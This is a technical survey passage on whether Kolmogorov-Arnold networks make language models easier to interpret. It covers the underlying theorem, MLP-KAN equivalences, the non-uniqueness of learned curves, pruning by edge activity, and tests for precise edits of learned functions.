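$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n}\phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big).$$

This is a KAN with two layers and $2n+1$ hidden nodes. One output of an FFN in the small GPT-2 is a continuous function of 768 numbers, so a KAN of this form could represent it over any bounded range with 1,537 hidden nodes.

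However, the inner functions $\phi_{q,p}$ in the theorem are the same for every $f$, so reading them would reveal nothing about the particular function. As Noorizadegan and colleagues explain, George Lorentz later showed that a single outer function can replace the original $2n+1$ outer functions. That one curve would then have to contain everything that distinguishes this GPT-2 output from any other continuous function of 768 numbers, so it would have to be extraordinarily complicated.

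The inner functions are also rough. In Kolmogorov's original proof, they are continuous but have no slope at any point. Mathematicians later found versions with limited steepness, but others proved that the inner functions can't all be smooth if they must work for every $f$. A plot of one looks like an irregular staircase, with smaller steps inside the larger ones.

Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued in 1989 that this roughness makes the theorem irrelevant to neural networks. They also objected that the outer functions depend on $f$ in a way that no fixed formula with adjustable parameters can capture. Věra Kůrková replied in 1991 with a paper called "Kolmogorov's theorem is relevant". She argued that networks only need to approximate a function. The inner functions then need the right values on only finitely many intervals, so a sum of ordinary S-shaped functions can approximate the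 staircase.

Kůrková's reply answers whether such a network can exist but does little for readability. The number of hidden nodes is no longer limited to $2n+1$ and may grow as the allowed error shrinks. A smooth approximation of a staircase with thousands of steps is also about as hard to describe as the staircase itself.

Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, accepts that the theorem's functions are too wild to train but finds the proof instructive. The first layer in the proof does not depend on $f$. It only spreads the inputs out so that the second layer can represent $f$. Freedman asks whether early layers of real networks play a similar part and suggests ways to test this, but reports no experiments. If early layers do play this part, a curve in one of them might have no role that a person could name, even if its shape were clear.

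Liu and colleagues argue that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and built from a few simple parts, and that extra layers can allow smooth curves where two layers would need rough ones. Their argument doesn't rely on the exact theorem. It is plausible for physics formulas, but they leave the question open for language.

### Simple curves, complicated networks

A network can be complex even if every curve in it is simple. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) considers deep KANs in which each edge is either a straight line or a copy of one fixed continuous curve. It proves that these networks can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, as long as the fixed curve isn't itself a straight line. A person could recognize every edge in such a network at a glance, since all the complexity would lie in how the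 edges connect.

The results on converting between MLPs and KANs support the same conclusion. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe a pair of theorems for networks with the activation function $\max(0, x)^k$, which is ReLU when $k = 1$:

- An MLP with $W$ units in each layer and $L$ layers has an exact KAN equivalent over a bounded range. The KAN has the same width, at most $2L$ layers and only two grid intervals.
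- A KAN whose edges are pure splines, without the SiLU term, has an exact MLP equivalent with at most $2L$ layers. Its width is $(G + 2k + 1)W^2$.

The simplest case shows how the second conversion works. A tent-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 is the sum of three ReLU terms:

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

One edge in a KAN therefore becomes three hidden units in an MLP. The function is the same, but a person reading the MLP sees a handful of weights instead of one plot.

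These theorems don't cover every network in use. GELU is not of the form $\max(0, x)^k$, and the fish model's edges contain SiLU. But, like the construction by Qiu and colleagues, they show that having the form of a KAN isn't enough to make a network understandable.

The best reply is that equivalent networks can differ greatly in size. For a pure-spline KAN of width 384 with cubic pieces and two grid intervals, the construction gives an MLP with layers 1.3 million units wide. Smoothness also matters, because a cubic spline can represent $x^2$ exactly, while straight lines joining points on the parabola between −1 and 1 need 32 pieces to stay within 0.001 of it. The theorems also prove only that equivalent networks exist, and don't show whether training finds them.

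Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the form matters in practice. They built a network with learned splines on its nodes and ordinary weight matrices between them, much like RAFT, and trained it on the same small formulas as their KANs. Its curves were much harder to interpret than the KANs' curves. They suspect that the weight matrices leave so much freedom that the curves don't have to take any particular shape. They call these results preliminary, and the networks were tiny.

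### Two accurate networks, different curves

Two deep KANs can fit the same data perfectly with different curves. In *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025) prove this for two-layer KANs, even after centring each curve to remove the free constants.

One reason is the freedom to stretch a hidden node, as in the toy problem. Another arises when two hidden nodes have outgoing curves that are straight lines of equal slope. If one node receives $\sin x$ and the other $x^2$, we could change these to $\sin x + 5x^3$ and $x^2 - 5x^3$, and the extra terms would cancel at the output. A reader would then see two unfamiliar curves instead of a sine and a parabola.

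When the curves in later layers are straight, the inputs don't interact, but changes in earlier curves can cancel out more easily.

Reassuringly, Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that the curves are unique, apart from stretching, shifting and flipping, when there is a single hidden node, at least two inputs matter, and the outer curve always rises or always falls. Alice's toy problem, whose outer curve is an exponential, meets these conditions, which helps explain why her reading was so convincing. The researchers leave open the case of several hidden nodes, and a transformer layer has hundreds.

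They conclude that a network's predictions can approach the truth as the data grow without its individual curves ever converging. Whether accurate networks learn the same curves therefore has to be tested.

### Experiments with wider and deeper KANs

After their single-layer network, Erdmann and colleagues trained KANs with hidden nodes. Rejection in the table measures how well a network filters out unwanted collisions. A rejection of 11.4 at a setting that keeps 70% of the wanted collisions means that one unwanted collision in 11.4 gets through.

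| KAN shape | Curves | Rejection (higher is better) | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| [22, 1] | 22 | 11.4 | curves resemble the known ratios |
| [22, 3, 1] | 69 | about 12.9 | curves clearly differ from the ratios |
| [22, 45, 1] | 1,035 | 15.2 | too complex to interpret easily |

Even with only three hidden nodes, each measurement has three curves, which can have quite different shapes. The researchers think that each node captures a different aspect of the data, but they don't identify those aspects. A large curve also no longer means that the measurement is important, because the curve's effect depends on how the next layer transforms it.

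The largest network in the table has about 8,300 parameters, roughly a thousandth of the fish model's. The researchers judged readability by looking at the plots, without a score or independent readers. Still, the [22, 3, 1] result is informative because the single-layer curves had a known meaning that disappeared with a hidden layer.

The knot experiment offers a rough measure of how formulas grow. Liu and colleagues trained three KANs to predict a knot's signature from the same three properties and converted each one into a formula:

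| KAN shape | Curves | Fitted constants in the formula | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1] | 3 | 10 | 62.6 |
| [3, 1, 1] | 4 | 11 | 71.9 |
| [3, 2, 1] | 8 | about two dozen | 84.0 |

The formula roughly doubles in length when the number of curves doubles. The extra length comes from fitting each curve separately and then nesting the results. The problem doesn't require it, since the mathematicians' one-line formula is nearly as accurate as the longest of the three.

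Adding depth did not make the network harder to read in *Forecasting VIX using interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2025), which predicts an index of expected stock market volatility. The main model has two hidden nodes. The researchers also tried a network with ten hidden nodes and a three-layer network with four nodes in each hidden layer. In both cases, training pruned many nodes, and most of the remaining curves were nearly straight. After the researchers replaced these curves with $y = x$ or $y = -x$, the whole network was a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it had.

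So a deeper KAN can stay readable if the problem is simple enough. But a weighted sum can't do what a language model does, and an ordinary linear regression would be just as easy to read.

### Agreement between training runs

Few studies compare the curves learned from different random seeds. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), researchers trained a KAN with 468 different seeds and an MLP with several hundred. Some seeds gave the KAN very large errors, while the MLP's results varied much less. The researchers didn't check whether the accurate KANs had similar curves.

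Liu and colleagues come closer to a test of agreement. They trained 200 small KANs, using 100 seeds and two penalty strengths, to find any relationship among 18 properties of knots. Each network had 18 learned curves and one fixed output function. All 200 fell into three groups, and each group had found a different relationship. In one group, three curves looked like logarithms, which amounts to

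$$\log V = \log \mu_r + \log \lambda, \quad\text{or}\quad V = \mu_r\lambda,$$

where $V$ is a volume and $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$ are two lengths. This is true by definition, so the curves were a correct reading of the data. Someone who trained only one network would have found one of the three relationships and had no sign that the others existed.

The setup did not fix which relationship these networks had to find, whereas language models trained on the same text all have the same task. So the result only hints at what might happen in a transformer. It does suggest sorting many runs into groups before concluding that their curves disagree.

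### When only a few units matter

A reader would face all $10^{18}$ paths only when trying to explain everything at once. A single behavior may depend on far fewer units. If it used three coordinates at the start and three in each of the fish model's six layers, it would involve $3 \times 3 \times 6 = 54$ curves and 2,187 paths. A person could look at all 54 curves in nine minutes.

Researchers call such a small working part a circuit. One example, the list-nesting detector in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, shows that a network doesn't have to spread every behavior over hundreds of units, at least when training forces most of its weights to be zero.

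Other networks may spread information across more neurons. In Freedman's example, an image classifier distinguishes cows, sheep, pigs and horses. Its last hidden layer may place the four animals at the corners of a tetrahedron that doesn't line up with the neurons, so several neurons together identify each animal. Freedman adds that encouraging sparsity during training might make individual neurons matter more.

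Finding a small circuit also doesn't remove the other curves from the sums. In $(x^2 + y)^2$, the curve for $x$ might belong to the circuit while $y$ is everything else reaching the hidden node. If $y$ stays near 3 in every test sentence, the circuit will seem to have one fixed effect, but in text where $y$ is −1, the same curve can push the output the other way. An explanation based on 54 curves therefore has to state the range of texts it covers.

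The closest evidence for transformers with learned functions is the case study in which Adler and colleagues traced sentiment features to particular polynomials in a small model. No published study seems to have counted how many edge functions a typical behavior depends on, or trained KAN transformers of several widths and depths to see whether that number grows. A useful first experiment would be to train the fish model with two, six and twelve layers, using several seeds at each depth, then replace the strongest curves with their fitted formulas and measure how much the predictions change.

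## Can a reader use a single function to prune or edit the model?

In a small language model, a reader can use the learned curves to decide what to delete. Alves and Vicente removed about a fifth of the edge functions from their 10-million-parameter spline KAN with almost no effect on its predictions. But they chose the functions by height, which doesn't require knowing what a function does. Changing a model's behavior in a chosen way is harder. The only published attempt in a language transformer with learned functions seems to be a case study of sentiment, which used a sparse autoencoder to find the right functions.

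### From describing to predicting

Someone can correctly call a curve a parabola without knowing whether the model needs it. A claim about the curve's role is riskier because it implies that removing or changing the curve will have a particular effect. In the toy problem, Alice could predict that deleting the curve for $y$ would leave the output unchanged wherever $y$ is 0 and divide it by $e$ wherever $y$ is 1. If the network did anything else, her reading would be wrong.

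*seqKAN* lists this kind of control as an advantage of KANs. A user can replace a spline with the familiar function it resembles, or prune a connection that seems to reflect noise in the data. This works best when the user knows the subject well enough to recognize a connection that shouldn't be there. Users can rarely do that for a coordinate of a language model.

The immediate effect of an edit is easy to calculate in a KAN layer. If we replace $\phi_{ji}$ with a new curve $\tilde\phi_{ji}$, output $j$ changes by

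$$\tilde\phi_{ji}(x_i) - \phi_{ji}(x_i),$$

and the layer's other outputs stay the same. In an MLP, changing one weight in $W_1$ alters a hidden unit that normally feeds every output, by an amount that depends on all the inputs. However, the KAN's later layers still react to the change in ways that the plot doesn't show.

There is more than one way to delete a curve. Setting it to zero also removes its average height, which is partly arbitrary because shifts in different curves can cancel. Mysore describes replacing the curve's output with its average over the data instead, which avoids this problem.

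### Pruning by height

Alves and Vicente ranked all 884,736 edge functions in the fish model by activity, the measure of typical height from their audit, and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. For comparison, they zeroed random edges. They also removed hidden units from an ordinary 11.6-million-parameter MLP model trained on the same conversations, choosing the units by activation size on text, by weight size, or at random.

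The table shows how much each model's loss rose after pruning, in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. A rise of 0.005 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 0.5% less probability than before.

| Share removed | KAN, least active edges | KAN, random edges | MLP, least active units | MLP, random units | MLP, smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
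| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.072 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.538 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 | 1.983 |

Removing the least active 20–25% of the KAN's edges raised the loss by less than 0.005 nats. When the researchers removed half the edges, the loss was 0.355 nats if they chose the least active ones and 1.87 if they chose at random. These losses are equivalent to choosing among 1.4 and 6.5 equally likely tokens, respectively.

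The MLP tolerated pruning nearly as well, so this tolerance isn't specific to KANs. At 30% pruning, Alves and Vicente report an increase of 0.008 for the KAN and 0.011 for the best MLP method, which removes units at random. Ranking the MLP's units by activation gives 0.013. Up to 30%, the MLP had so many expendable units that ranking them didn't help.

In the KAN, removing a random 10% of edges did more harm than removing the least active 30%, so activity does identify expendable edges. But some of the damage from random removal may come from zeroing tall curves, which loses their average heights. Replacing each removed curve with its average instead of zero would show how much. It might also allow more pruning, because a tall, flat curve counts as active even though a constant could replace it.

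Calculating activity requires only the trained parameters, while ranking MLP units by activation requires running the model on text. Ranking them by weight size needs no text either, but from 30% onward it did worse than choosing at random. The KAN's ranking still depends on data indirectly, because training fitted each grid to the values passing through the model.

Pruning these edges didn't require reading any curves, because a function that stays close to zero can't add much to its output, whatever its shape. Removing a quarter of the edges would still leave a reader about 660,000 curves to look at.

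A small average increase in loss can also include a large increase on one topic. The fish conversations cover 60 topics. If a 0.005-nat average increase came entirely from one topic with a sixtieth of the tokens, the loss on that topic would rise by 0.3 nats and roughly double. Alves and Vicente report only the average, and Alves lists as an open question which edges matter for fish talk and which for language in general.

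### Deleting the functions that matter most

Mysore ran the opposite test on a forecasting KAN with about 2.2 million parameters, deleting the highest-ranked functions to see whether they mattered. This model isn't a language transformer, but its edge functions have the same form as the fish model's. Mysore ranked the functions by range, the difference between a curve's highest and lowest values, which doesn't change when the whole curve moves up or down.

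On weather data, deleting the top 50 functions ranked by range from one part of the network raised the forecasting error by 0.15%. Deleting 50 random ones had no measurable effect on average over 50 draws. The top-ranked functions also mattered more than random ones on the other three datasets in the test. Range therefore identifies functions that the model uses, but deleting 50 of them makes little difference in a layer with roughly 84,000.

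Deleting any one of the three top-ranked functions barely changed the error. This doesn't prove that the function is useless, because *Position* (2026) points out that removing a part may have no effect when the model has spread the information over many parts. If ten functions each carry a tenth of a signal, deleting one leaves 90% of it. A reader would have to understand and edit all ten as a group.

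Mysore also used the data to rank edges, multiplying each edge's output by how sensitive the forecast is to small changes in that output. On the weather data, deleting the top-ranked functions did about one-twentieth as much damage as deleting those with the largest range. One possible reason is that sensitivity to a small change is a poor guide to the effect of removing a function completely.

### Editing sentiment

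Adler and colleagues went beyond deletion in their small transformer trained on children's stories. After tracing sentiment features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to particular polynomial edge functions, they changed those polynomials to alter what they call alignment-related outputs. (Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend.)

A KAN makes such tracing easier than an MLP does. An SAE typically computes how active a feature is by taking a weighted sum of the values it reads, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Suppose that it reads the outputs $y_j$ of a single-layer KAN block like those in the fish model. Since each $y_j$ is a sum of edge functions, we can regroup the weighted sum by input:

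$$\sum_j w_j\,y_j = \sum_i \psi_i(x_i), \qquad \psi_i(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_{ji}(x).$$

Each feature therefore has one combined curve $\psi_i$ for each input coordinate. In the fish model, a reader could plot 384 combined curves for a feature instead of the block's 147,456 separate ones. If the edge functions are cubic polynomials, the combined curves are too. An MLP can't be broken down this way because it mixes the inputs before applying its activation function.

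The meaning still comes from the SAE, whose features people label by looking at the texts that activate them. In their abstract, Adler and colleagues report that the edit changed the outputs but give no figures for the size of the effect, its side effects or any controls. Their case study is evidence that someone can find and edit relevant polynomials, but not that such edits are precise or work better than edits to an MLP.

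Editing a single function is likely to have side effects because of superposition. Changing one edge function alters one output coordinate, which probably carries parts of many features. A reader could change several edge functions together so that their effects on other features cancel. But if there are many more features than coordinates, no edit can leave all the others exactly as they were.

The label may also be wrong. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine training data in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either property, and only different data would show which one. In children's stories, sad words may tend to come in the middle and happy ones at the end, so a "sentiment" feature could partly track position in the story.

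Lee and colleagues also report that edits based on SAE features work on some inputs but fail or have unintended effects on others. In one case, an SAE feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Other edits have been useful. For example, strengthening features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) improved a model's performance on code that needed them.

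### How precise can an edit be?

The fish model's spline grid is too coarse for precise edits. Three of its five bumps cover the whole input range and the other two cover half of it, so changing one coefficient bends half or all of the curve. A finer grid should let a reader change how an edge responds to large inputs without changing its response to small ones.

With 20 intervals, each bump would cover at most about a fifth of an evenly spaced grid. But finer grids also gave the fish model rougher curves and a higher loss. In these models, the coarsest grid made curves easiest to read but hardest to edit locally.

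The shared rational functions in KAT and RAFT are harder to edit precisely, because changing one to alter a single behavior would affect everything else its channels or hidden units do.

Such broad changes can still adapt a model to a whole task. When Yin and colleagues used NoRA on a 5.5-million-parameter vision transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from about 77.6% with 8 groups of channels to 79.6% with 64, so finer control over the curves helped. But training chose the changes, and nobody read a curve, decided how to alter it and predicted the result.

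### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test starts with a prediction made before the edit. Lee and colleagues say that a testable claim needs a stable part to act on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. RAFT, with 110 million parameters, is an easy case. Its top curve is nearly flat on MNLI and QQP, so someone could predict that deleting the top feed-forward block would barely change accuracy on those tasks, then delete the block and measure the change.

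The fish model would allow a more specific prediction. A reader might claim that certain edges help it produce food words, and predict that flattening them will lower the probability of those words by a stated amount. As a control, the reader should make equally large changes to random edges of similar height. Without this control, a drop might only show that large edits harm the model.

The test also needs an MLP trained on the same text with about the same number of parameters and the same loss. Researchers can also use an SAE to edit an MLP. They could adjust the two edits until both reduce the probability of food words equally, then compare the damage to the other 59 topics. If editing damages the MLP no more than the KAN, the readable curves haven't made editing more precise.

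An average loss is not enough to measure unintended change. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends that researchers report interventions with numbers for preservation, localization and minimality. For an edited curve, these could show how much other behavior survives, whether the effect stays where the reader expected it, and whether a smaller edit would have been enough. The choice of edits also matters, since *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) found that conclusions about circuits in GPT-2 small can depend on which interventions researchers sample.

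Finally, the edit should work in contexts that weren't used to choose it. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why, using attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers about adding and subtracting clock times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of question. The most important head carried readable information about the task, and restoring its normal activity while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage.

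This head carries general context, not an instruction to add. To test whether it determines which operation the model performs, Quirke copied its activity from an addition question into a subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 nats when the copied activity came from a question asking for the same operation as the target.

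Quirke found no clean transfer in any of the roughly eight combinations of model and task that went through the full test. The method can detect transferable states, since it found them in simpler control experiments. Similarly, an edge function in a KAN could pass the easier tests without doing what its label suggests. For example, a sentiment edit developed on children's stories should also work on film reviews, changing their tone but not which film they describe.
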